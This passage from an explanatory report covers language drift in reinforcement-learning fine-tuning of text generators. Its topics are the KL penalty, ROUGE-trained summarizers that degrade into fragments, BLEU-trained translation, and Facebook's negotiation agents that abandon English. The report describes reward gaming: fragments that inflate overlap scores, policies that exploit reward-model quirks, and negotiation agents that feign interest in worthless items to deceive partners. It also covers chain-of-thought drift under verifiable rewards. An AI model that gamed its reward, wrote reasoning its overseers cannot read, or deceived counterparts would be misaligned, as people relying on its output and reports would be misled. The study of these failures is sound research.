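# Language drift in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of text generators, and the KL penalty

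## Training a text generator on a reward

Language drift is the movement of a text generator's output away from human language during training on a reward. The reward is a number that a program assigns to each finished text, based for example on how closely a summary matches one by a human writer or whether two negotiating programs reached a good deal. Researchers began training neural text generators this way around 2015. Over the next three years, some of their systems wrote summaries that scored well but read badly, and some negotiation programs drifted away from English. From 2019 on, most such training included a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the generator for diverging from the model that training started from, and gross breakdowns of language became rare. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the penalty, because the starting models, rewards and training algorithms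 changed in the same years.

### From next-word prediction to a score

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters here.) To generate text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker.

Developers usually fit such a model by maximum-likelihood training. The program runs through human-written text and, at each position, adjusts its weights so that the word the human writer actually used becomes more probable. For a text of words $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the quantity to minimise is

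$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a human-written word adds about 0.69 to this loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. The large losses come from words that people use but the model gives very low probability, so training keeps raising the probability of those words.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) identified two mismatches between next-word training and what people want from a text generator. In training, the model continues human text, but in use it continues its own, so early mistakes compound. The loss also measures each word separately, while evaluators score the finished text. The paper's remedy was reinforcement learning, which treats the choice of each next word as an action and gives a reward only when the text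 is complete. In this setting, the text generator is called the policy.

The training rule is a policy gradient. Its oldest form, REINFORCE, dates from 1992:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text the policy sampled in response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th word, and $y_{<t}$ is the words before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, assigned to that word. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes the word more likely. $R(x,y)$ is the reward for the whole text, $b$ is a baseline, usually an average of the rewards of comparable samples, and $\alpha$ sets the step size.

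Suppose the policy writes two summaries of the same article, which score 0.6 and 0.2, and the baseline is 0.4. The update makes every word of the first summary a little more likely in its context and every word of the second a little less likely, including words that didn't affect the score.

As Ranzato and colleagues point out, the policy gradient is almost the same as the gradient in maximum-likelihood training. The difference is that it raises or lowers the probability of a word the policy itself drew, while maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of a word a person wrote. The update no longer uses human text, so human language influences the policy only through its initial weights and whatever the reward happens to measure.

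Reward training of text generally begins with a model that can already write, because starting from random weights leaves too many possible sentences to search. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ different ten-word sentences, and Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from random weights in reasonable time. A model that had already learned one of their datasets was, roughly speaking, choosing among 50 words at each step, compared with about 10,000 for an untrained model. Drift is the loss of writing ability that the model had before reward training.

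### Two routes out of human language

Any automatic score only approximates what people want, so odd text may earn a high score. The score may count words shared with a human summary, or it may come from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score outputs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model raises the score of such text. This kind of drift is systematic, since each update moves the policy towards text that the score overrates.

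Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximizing expected reward alone would cause problems even if the reward were perfect. The best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse and list lost fluency and lost variety among its symptoms. Only the lost variety follows directly from their argument. A policy that gives the same excellent summary every time is monotonous but still readable, and it loses fluency only if the highest-scoring text is itself odd.

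Drift can also arise when the score does not depend on form at all. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) analyse models that write a chain of thought (reasoning text before the answer) and receive a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking whether the final answer is correct. All reasoning that leads to the right answer earns the same reward, however strange the text is. They prove that drift has no upper limit under such a reward, whereas supervised training on a fixed dataset limits drift because the dataset does not change. As they note, the result does not show that drift will happen. The reward permits drift, but something else has to cause it.

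Language can drift by chance alone. Suppose two phrasings lead to the right answer equally often. Averaged over endless samples, the updates favour neither. But a real batch is small, and if the odder phrasing happens to appear in more of the correct answers, the update makes it more likely. It then tends to appear more often in the next batch, and no term in the update pulls it back. A gene variant with no effect on fitness can take over a small population in the same way. The policy also uses the same weights for all its output, so a change that improves the answers can shift word choice elsewhere.

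In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) rewarded a translation model according to how well a second model could translate its English messages into another language. Nothing in the reward favoured ending a message, and the first model tended to keep repeating the same token until the researchers capped the message length.

A better score closes the first of these routes and does nothing about indifference to form. That will matter for the explanations below.

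### Kinds of drift

A hypothetical program turns forecast data into short notices and is rewarded when a second program uses the notice to pick out the right weather map. At the start of training, it writes "Rain is likely in the north this evening." The examples in the table are invented variations on that notice.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language drift | Any movement of the output away from human language during training on a reward | "Snow snow likely north", with "snow" standing for rain |
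| Drift of form | Loss of grammar, fluency or normal word frequencies | "Rain rain is likely north the evening" |
| Drift of meaning | Words stay fluent but no longer mean what they mean to people | "Snow is likely in the north this evening", with "snow" standing for rain |
| Degenerate text | Output that has lost readable form altogether: fragments, word salad, endless repetition | "north north north north north north" |

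Lee and colleagues call drift of form "syntactic", while Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, call it "structural". Both call drift of meaning "semantic". A policy can drift in form without producing degenerate text, which is the extreme case. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe dialogue agents that slowly lose grammar and meaning while they get better at their task.

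Drift of form is easier to catch than drift of meaning. A separate language model will give "Rain rain is likely north the evening" a low probability. It won't do the same for the sentence about snow, which is good English, so catching drift of meaning requires comparing the sentence with the weather map. A notice can also be fluent and true but still carry a private signal between the two programs, which Lazaridou and colleagues call pragmatic drift.

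### KL divergence

Charging a policy for moving requires a measure of how far it has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over draws from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the draw is under $P$ than under $Q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value.

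Let the reference model, the frozen copy of the model from which training started, give three possible next words the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. After some training the policy gives the same words 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The divergence of the policy from the reference is

$$0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.90} + 0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.09} + 0.80\ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.01} \approx -0.220 + 0.011 + 3.506 \approx 3.30 \text{ nats.}$$

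The other way round it is

$$0.90\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.10} + 0.09\ln\tfrac{0.09}{0.10} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.80} \approx 1.978 - 0.009 - 0.044 \approx 1.92 \text{ nats.}$$

Nearly all of the 3.30 comes from the third word, which the policy now uses most of the time and the reference model rarely uses.

The KL penalty uses the first order, with the policy in front, which Lambert calls the reverse KL. This order is convenient because training already draws samples from the policy, so the only remaining step is to compare the log-probabilities that the two models assign to the sampled words. The penalty strongly discourages text that is improbable under the reference model, such as word salad, but does very little to discourage the policy from narrowing its range of outputs. In the example, if a policy always produced the first word, the divergence would be $\ln(1/0.90)$, about 0.11 nats. With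 the order swapped, it would be infinite, because the policy gives probability zero to two words that the reference model sometimes uses.

Maximum-likelihood training minimises a KL divergence with the human data as the first argument, the reverse of the order in the KL penalty, so the loss is high when a model rules out words that people use. Sullivan and Koller also put human language first when they define language drift as a KL divergence. A policy can therefore have a small KL penalty but a large drift by their definition, just because it has stopped using most of the phrasings a human writer could use.

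The divergences at each word add up over a whole text. A hundred words averaging 0.1 nats each total 10 nats, so comparing a per-word figure with one for a complete summary requires knowing the summary's length.

### Why did degenerate text become rare?

Four explanations are on offer, and they do not exclude one another.

Korbak and colleagues make the strongest case that the KL penalty prevents the text from degrading. They list seven kinds of task, from translation to code generation, in which maximising reward alone degraded the text, and they observe that methods which minimise a KL divergence without any reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that the divergence term accounts for the success. But five of the seven cases date from 2019 or earlier, when the starting models were also much weaker, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of stronger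 models. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models now switch the penalty off, so those models can be used to test this explanation.

Stronger pretrained models could have prevented word salad instead. A policy gradient can only reinforce text that the policy samples, and a model that almost never produces word salad gives it almost none to reinforce. The summariser of Ranzato and colleagues was a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, trained on about 179,000 pairs of news sentences and headlines. Later models are pretrained on a large part of the text on the internet.

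Rewards may also have become harder to satisfy with nonsense. Incoherent text can raise an overlap score if it contains the right words, but it seldom ends in the correct solution to an equation. According to Lambert, most training on verifiable rewards uses no reward model, because over-optimisation is much less of a problem there. This is at most a partial explanation, because checking the answer does not constrain the form of the reasoning before it, and Sullivan and Koller find that drift is unbounded in that situation.

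The last candidate is small training steps on the policy's own samples. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, stops pushing a word's probability up or down once it has moved by more than a set fraction since the samples were drawn. Lambert also describes findings, called RL's Razor, that training on a model's own samples favours solutions close to the starting model in KL divergence. Training on own samples cannot be the whole answer, because the REINFORCE systems that broke down did that too. The limit on step size is newer, but it applies only to movement since the last batch was sampled, so thousands of small steps can still take the policy very far from the reference model.

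## 2015 to 2018: summaries trained on overlap scores

The first neural text generators trained on a reward were built for translation, image captioning and summarization. These fields already judged their systems by automatic scores that count words shared with a human-written text, so researchers could use those scores as the reward. They also hoped to fix what Ranzato and colleagues named exposure bias, which arises because a model isn't trained to continue its own text.

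Ordinary gradient training cannot optimise an overlap score directly. A small change in the weights shifts the word probabilities slightly, but usually leaves the most probable words and the count of shared words unchanged. The count jumps only when one word replaces another, and between jumps its gradient is zero, so it gives no direction in which to adjust the weights. The policy gradient avoids this problem because it differentiates the log-probability of the sampled text and uses the score only as a multiplier.

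### Translation and captions

Ranzato and colleagues switched gradually from supervised next-word training to reinforcement learning. After an initial supervised phase, their algorithm applied the reward to only the last two or three words of each sentence and kept next-word training for the rest. It then extended the reward towards the start until it covered the whole sentence. On German–English translation, this raised BLEU, a score based on word sequences shared with a human translation, from 17.74 to 20.73. On headline writing, it raised the summarization score ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22. But the headline model trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the purely supervised model, so at least some of the gain was specific to the score used in training.

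Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, tried reward training on a far larger model, with 36 million English–French sentence pairs. Their reward was a variant of BLEU suited to single sentences, and they added the supervised objective with a weight of 0.017 to stabilise training. An ensemble of eight supervised models scored 40.35 on BLEU, and eight models refined with the reward scored 41.16. Bilingual raters then scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. The average was 4.46 before reward training and 4.44 after, so the raters saw no improvement, although the language had not broken down. The researchers thought the sample might be too small, the BLEU gain might be too slight for people to notice, or BLEU might not match what people value. They left reward training out of their experiments on Google's production data.

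Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) simplified the policy gradient in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Their baseline is the score of the model's own greedy caption, generated by taking the most probable word at every step, so they don't need a second network to estimate the expected score.

Their main reward was CIDEr, an overlap score that compares a caption with several human ones and gives more weight to rarer phrases. Training on it raised one model's CIDEr from 90.9 to 106.3, and the other overlap scores also rose. Training on a different score, METEOR, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr to 80.5.

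Reward training could also improve the language. For a photograph of a boat in an unusual place, the best caption from the supervised models was "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". The models trained on CIDEr produced "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". They also assigned their caption a much higher probability per word, with a geometric mean of about 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the supervised caption.

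Self-critical training spread quickly. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020), Luo calls it popular and gives CIDEr for captions and ROUGE for summaries as typical rewards. A captioning system in *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still used a variant of it.

### ROUGE and the price of a fragment

ROUGE is a family of scores that compare a summary with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the share of the summary that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the summary covers. The usual figure, the F-score, combines the two:

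$$F = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2m}{n + r}$$

For ROUGE-1, $m$ is the number of matching words, $n$ is the number of words in the summary, and $r$ is the number of words in the reference. Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100.

If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the summary "the cat sat" has perfect precision but covers only three of the six words, so its ROUGE-1 F-score is 0.67. If the scorer ignores punctuation and capitals, "the cat sat. On. The" scores much higher because it covers five of the six words.

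| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| the cat sat. On. The | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| mat the on sat cat the | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The last row is the reference with its words in reverse order. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L score it lower because they depend on word order, but neither protects against the fragments in the second row.

The formula also shows when an extra word pays. Suppose a further word has probability $p$ of matching. Adding it raises the expected F-score if

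$$\frac{2(m+p)}{n+1+r} > \frac{2m}{n+r}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{m}{n+r} = \frac{F}{2}$$

For a summary that scores 0.40, adding any word with more than a one-in-five chance of matching raises the expected score, whether or not the word completes a sentence. Common words such as "the" and "in" often have a better chance than that, as long as the reference contains an occurrence that the summary has not yet matched. The same condition holds for ROUGE-L, with $p$ as the chance that the word lengthens the shared sequence.

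### A summarizer trained on ROUGE-L

The best-known failure of the period comes from *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* by Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017). They trained a network to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using 287,113 articles with human-written summaries. The articles averaged 632 tokens and the summaries 53.

Their network was small by later standards. Two recurrent networks of 200 units each read the article, one forwards and one backwards, and a third of 400 units wrote the summary. Summarizers of the time tended to repeat themselves, so one mechanism steered the network away from parts of the article it had already used, and another let it look back at the words it had already written. The program also blocked any three-word sequence from appearing twice when it generated the final summaries. A separate mechanism let the network copy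 rare words from the article.

Paulus and colleagues first trained the network by maximum likelihood. Starting from those weights, they then trained one version on the reward alone, with the self-critical loss

$$L_{\mathrm{rl}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the article, $y^s$ a sampled summary, $\hat{y}$ the greedy summary and $r$ the ROUGE-L score. The greedy score comes first in the bracket because training lowers a loss instead of raising a reward.

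For 100 test articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts). They did not know which system had written each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
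| Reward and supervised mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone had the highest ROUGE-1 score and the least readable summaries. It scored 2.86 points higher than the supervised model on ROUGE-1 but 2.58 points lower on a ten-point readability scale. A baseline that uses the first three sentences of each article as the summary, with no training, scores 39.2 on ROUGE-1.

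One of the paper's examples is an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only summary opens with two good sentences, copied almost word for word from the article, then breaks into fragments and ends "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1. The supervised summary of the same article scored 41.58, though it was written in complete sentences apart from a stray "The Briton."

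Paulus and colleagues found that the most common problem in these summaries was short, truncated sentences towards the end. The rating of 4.18 fits a text that starts well and finishes badly. In this report's terms, the ending is degenerate text and the summary as a whole shows drift of form.

They do not explain why the fragments gathered at the end, but the way the F-score is calculated may be the reason. Once a summary has used the article's most obvious content, another full sentence may add many words that aren't in the reference, while a lone "In" can add only one. If a fragment adds a match, training also makes every word before it more likely.

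Using ROUGE-2 as the reward caused a different problem. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

Captioning systems had a similar problem. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (2018) reports that a self-critical captioner produced captions with bad endings but high CIDEr scores. Rennie and colleagues had already found that including the end-of-sentence marker in the scored text was crucial for getting better captions by training on CIDEr. This plausibly helps because, when the marker counts as a word, a caption that ends on "with a" contains a sequence, "a" followed by the marker, that matches no human caption.

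The ratings probably understate the damage in one respect. The program blocked repeated three-word sequences, so the raters could not have seen a summary stuck in a loop, even if reward training had made loops more likely. The block did not prevent the fragments, which were another kind of degeneration.

### Mixing in supervised training

Paulus and colleagues repaired most of the damage by combining the two losses:

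$$L_{\mathrm{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\mathrm{rl}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\mathrm{ml}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{ml}}$ is the maximum-likelihood loss on the human summary. They reasoned that ROUGE measures overlap, while a language model gives a better measure of whether text reads naturally. The supervised loss is in effect the loss of a language model conditioned on the article.

The supervised loss has more influence than its weight of 0.0016 suggests, because the weights partly compensate for the different sizes of the two losses. The reward loss has a weight of 0.9984, which is 624 times as large, but it contains the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is usually a small number. If that difference is 0.05, the factor on each sampled word is about 0.05, against 0.0016 on each human word, a ratio of roughly 31 to 1. The supervised loss also has a steadier effect, because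 it always favours the human summary, whereas the effect of the reward loss varies with the summary the policy samples.

The mixed version kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and received the best ratings for both readability and relevance. Its lead over the supervised model is small (7.04 against 6.76 for readability) and may be due to chance, since only 100 articles were rated and no margin of error was reported. Its lead over the model trained only with reinforcement learning, which scored 4.18, is much less likely to be. The mixed model still made factual errors. Its summary of the Button article contains the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but false.

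This remedy ties the policy to the human summaries, whereas a KL penalty ties it to the model it started from. The supervised loss does not penalize distance from that starting point, so the policy can move any distance as long as it still gives the human summaries a high probability. A KL penalty would apply to that movement even if it brought the policy closer to human writing.

The supervised loss and the KL penalty also act on different text. The supervised loss covers only the next word after human writing. The network learns from it that a full stop rarely follows "Lewis Hamilton has" in a human summary, but is never trained on what should follow "laps. . In.", because no human summary contains that. Any protection there has to come from generalisation. A KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples, including the odd ones. The supervised loss does more to preserve variety, though.

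Mixing also requires a human-written text for each training example. This added no work with ROUGE, which already requires a reference text, but it would add work with rewards that score a text without a reference. Researchers building dialogue agents used a similar method, alternating reward updates with supervised ones.

Other groups restricted what the reward could change. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) split the summarizer into one network that picks sentences from the article and another that rewrites them. They trained only the first on the ROUGE reward and froze the second, so the training could not damage the system's grammar. In their human evaluation, the summaries were as fluent as those of a conventional supervised model. The captioning researchers who reported bad endings instead guided reward training with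 a simple model of word sequences built from the training captions. The bad endings disappeared and the scores stayed comparable. This method is closer to a KL penalty than freezing a network is, because it relies on a fixed model of language.

### Was the reward or the training at fault?

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, repeated the experiment with a different network and found a worse collapse in readability. Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62, but three English speakers who rated summaries of 50 articles scored readability at 2.14 out of 10, down from 7.07. The damage also showed in ROUGE-2, a related overlap score, which fell from 17.78 to 16.30. The summaries often began sensibly and became meaningless as they grew longer, as Paulus and colleagues had also found.

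Scialom and colleagues combined the reward with a supervised loss in all their reward-trained models, including the one that collapsed. So adding a supervised loss does not guarantee readable text.

They also tried a reward that combined ROUGE-L with the accuracy and confidence of a question-answering network, which had to answer questions about the article from the summary alone. When they fitted the weights of the three parts to human ratings, readability was 6.96, almost the same as before reward training, and relevance rose from 5.82 to 6.21. With equal weights, which gave ROUGE-L a larger share, readability was 5.94. A summary has to make some sense before a question-answering network can use it, so fragments are less likely to score well under this reward.

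However, this comparison may not isolate the effect of the reward. For the question-answering rewards, Scialom and colleagues weighted the reward loss and the supervised loss equally, which gave supervised training far more influence than it had in the mix of Paulus and colleagues, where the reward loss had a weight of 0.9984. Scialom and colleagues interpret the lower weight on the reward loss as a sign that these rewards do not need supervised training to keep summaries readable, but the lower weight means more supervised training. If the ROUGE model used the older weight, then the readable models had both a better reward and more supervised training, and the two effects cannot be separated using the ratings. The comparison between fitted and equal weights avoids this problem because both models used the same mix of losses, and it supports the view that the reward itself matters.

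Evidence that ROUGE was a poor guide also comes from outside reward training. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles and found a rank correlation between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE. About six in ten of the summaries that ROUGE classed as good were not good according to the human raters. The field trusted ROUGE because it ranks whole systems reliably when averaged over many articles, but reward training uses it on one summary at a time, where it is weak.

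Böhm and colleagues responded by training a reward function on the human ratings, an early form of the reward model.

### How far did reward training move a translation model?

As far as the published results show, translation systems trained on BLEU did not produce output that ended in fragments, possibly because the reward barely changed the systems.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English translation model with a reward based on BLEU, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score rose to 30.72. In this experiment, almost all of the improvement came without any information from the reward about translation quality.

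They attribute much of it to what they call the peakiness effect, in which words that were already likely become more so. Suppose the model gives word A probability 0.9 and word B probability 0.1, and every word gets a reward of 1. Each draw of A raises A's internal score by 0.1 times the step size, and each draw of B lowers it by 0.9 times the step size. These changes cancel on average. But training visits most contexts only a few times, so in most of them the model draws only A, and A's probability rises. In the model trained on BLEU, the average entropy of the next-word distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

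Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715. The reward was 2 for the best word, 1 for the ten words that were most likely at the start, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 updates, the best word became the most likely only if it had started as the second most likely. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, because the policy almost never sampled it. In the real translation model, when the most likely word was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

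Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, answered that the result depends on how much the model has left to learn. They first took a model already trained on subtitles of TED talks and gave it reward training on the same material. BLEU rose by about 0.5 at most, a small change like that in the earlier study. They then took a model trained on a different corpus and used the reward to adapt it to the talks. Policy-gradient training raised its BLEU score of 20.35 by up to 4.5 points, and a related method that compares five sampled translations at a time raised it by 6.7.

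In that second experiment, a constant reward made the distribution peakier than any other setting did but gave no notable improvement, which is strong evidence that peakiness alone does not produce the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that correct words could move up from low ranks, especially if the policy sampled unlikely words more often or if training subtracted a baseline from the reward, so that poor translations became less likely.

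The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found small gains when the starting model was already well suited to the task. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, also reports that reward training had difficulty improving on stronger systems. Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that this difficulty is not a general limit of policy gradients.

Peakiness alone moves a model towards its own most probable wording, which reduces variety without making the text incoherent, and a KL penalty would do little to prevent it. A model drifts towards fragments only if the reward scores them highly and the model samples them often enough to learn from them. ROUGE did score fragments highly, and the summarizers evidently sampled them often enough, perhaps because models rarely give full stops and short common words very low probability. The translation models that stayed fluent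 had often changed very little, and Google's loss also included a supervised term, so their fluency is weak evidence that reward training was safe without a constraint on drift.

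## 2016 to 2018: negotiation agents that stopped using English

A conversation has no single right next line, so word overlap with a human reply is a poor reward for a dialogue agent. Researchers instead wrote a scoring formula by hand or gave the agents a task whose result a program could score. Hand-written formulas produced some repetitive talk. The best-known case of language drift came from a bargaining task, in which two of Facebook's negotiation programs exchanged strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me".

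### Hand-made rewards for conversation

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) started with a recurrent network trained on about 80 million exchanges from film and television subtitles. Such networks tend to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, because the reply is common in the data and fits most questions. When two copies talk to each other, they soon repeat the same line to each other.

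Li and colleagues had two copies of an agent converse and scored each turn on three properties. The reward was higher if the turn made eight listed dull replies, such as "I have no idea", less probable as the next turn, and if it differed from the same agent's previous turn. The third part of the reward carried half of the total weight and guarded against replies that score well but are ungrammatical or incoherent. It summed the log-probability of the reply under the original supervised model and the log-probability of the preceding turn given the reply, under a second model trained in the reverse direction. Unlike a KL penalty, this reward did not include the policy's own log-probability.

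The sample replies in the paper are grammatical. Simulated conversations between the reward-trained agents lasted 4.48 turns on average before they became dull or repetitive, compared with 2.68 for the plain supervised model. When judging whole conversations, judges preferred the reward-trained agents in 72% of cases and a stronger baseline in 12%. For single replies, the split was nearly even, at 40% to 36%.

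Some conversations still fell into loops. One agent asks "How old are you?", the other answers "Twelve. What's your name?", the first replies "Daniel." and the second asks "How old are you?" Because the loop is three turns long and the agents alternate, neither repeats its own previous turn, so the repetition penalty hardly applies. Li and colleagues attributed the loops to their model's short conversation history. They also concluded that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that rewards from people would be better.

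### Books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), agents exchange messages to divide a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each agent's reward is the value of the items it ends up with, so the reward doesn't require a definition of a good conversation.

The pool holds five to seven items. Each player sees the pool and its own values for the items, which total 10 points over the whole pool, but not the other player's values. The values are random, within limits that prevent both players from scoring 10. When one player signals that they have a deal, each separately states who gets what, and both score zero if their statements conflict. After ten turns, they can also give up and score zero.

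In an example from Lewis and colleagues, two players divide three books, two hats and a ball. A book is worth 1 point to the first player, a hat 3 and the ball 1. For the second player, the values are 2, 1 and 2. The first player asks for all the books and hats, the second asks for a book as well as the ball, and the first agrees. The first player scores 8 and the second 4.

The researchers paid online workers to play the game and collected 5,808 dialogues. These averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, for a total of about 290,000 words, roughly a six-hundredth of the news text available to the summarizer of Paulus and colleagues. The agents were not pretrained on any other text, and the network that read and wrote the messages had 128 recurrent units. After maximum-likelihood training, it wrote fluent English, though 76% of its messages in games against itself copied a training message word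 for word. It also compromised too readily when negotiating.

Lewis and colleagues then trained it with REINFORCE. After each game, every word $x_t$ that the learning agent had written received the credit

$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu), \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

where $r$ is the agent's score, $\mu$ is the running average of past scores and $T$ is the length of the dialogue. If the average is 6 and the agent gets a deal worth 8, the last word receives a credit of 2 and a word twenty places earlier about 0.72. Whether the words form an English sentence makes no difference.

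### Why two learners leave English

The agents diverged from human language when Lewis and colleagues updated both of them. In its announcement of the research, Facebook described this as the agents developing "their own language for negotiating".

The drift happens because the reward depends only on the deal. If two agents bargain in English, swapping the words "hat" and "ball" in everything they both write and read would leave every deal, and so every reward, unchanged. The same is true of any other consistent swap of words, so an enormous number of codes earn exactly as much as English, which differs from them only because training started there.

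When the reward doesn't depend on the form of the text, training can make an odd phrase more likely by chance. Here, training also strengthens the other agent's response to that phrase. Because the agents change together, neither loses points for leaving English. They still benefit from sharing a code, since conflicting statements earn both of them nothing, but any code will do. The reward protects grammar even less than vocabulary, because an article or a full stop that never changes the partner's decision has no effect on it.

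The code can also be very small. With three books, two hats and a ball, there are only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to divide the pool, so 24 signals would cover every proposal. In The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and intern at OpenAI, called such codes a "very general phenomenon" and explained that the tasks are very limited and the agents' language reflects that.

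### A frozen partner and supervised updates

To limit language drift, Lewis and colleagues trained only one agent, against a frozen copy of the supervised model. The frozen partner responds to words roughly as people in the dataset did and can't learn a new code, so an agent that writes "hat" when it needs the ball tends to get the wrong item.

They also made one supervised update, on a batch of 16 human examples, after every four reward updates. This serves the same purpose as the mixed loss that Paulus and colleagues used for summaries. The supervised updates were less frequent but had a learning rate of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the reward updates. Training used 4,086 practice conversations. If each produced one reward update, the agent also received about 1,000 supervised updates, enough to go through the human dialogues about one and a half times.

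Freezing the partner and adding supervised updates guard against different kinds of drift. With a frozen partner, an agent tends to lose reward if it changes what a word means, but not if it uses bad grammar and the partner concedes anyway. The supervised updates act directly on the form of the agent's sentences. Lewis and colleagues do not report results for either remedy alone.

### What the repaired agent did

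Lewis and colleagues checked the agent's language by measuring its perplexity on human messages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so a model with a perplexity of 5.47 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about five and a half equally likely words. Reward training raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.86, which corresponds to an increase in loss of 0.07 nats per word. The researchers also had the models rank the message a person had sent among 2,083 candidates. The average rank of the human message was 521.8 before reward training and 517.6 after it, so by this measure the language had not moved away from human usage.

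Lewis and colleagues caution that a rise in perplexity may reflect different choices about what to say rather than worse language. Some of their agents pretended to want worthless items so they could concede them later, while the people in the dataset were generally honest. An agent that bargains this way will predict human messages less well even if its English is perfect.

Perplexity on human messages can also understate drift. Suppose a policy wrote nonsense in 40% of its messages and otherwise behaved exactly like the supervised model. Each human message would keep 60% of its old probability, so the loss would rise by $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats per message. Over 7.6 words, that is again about 0.07 nats per word. The agents' games with people are better evidence that they still wrote English, because few of those people seemed to realise that their partner was a program.

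The table gives average scores, with failed negotiations counted as zero. With rollouts, the agent plans by drafting ten messages, simulating several continuations of the conversation after each, and sending the message with the highest expected score.

| Agent | Score against the supervised model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
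| Reward-trained | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
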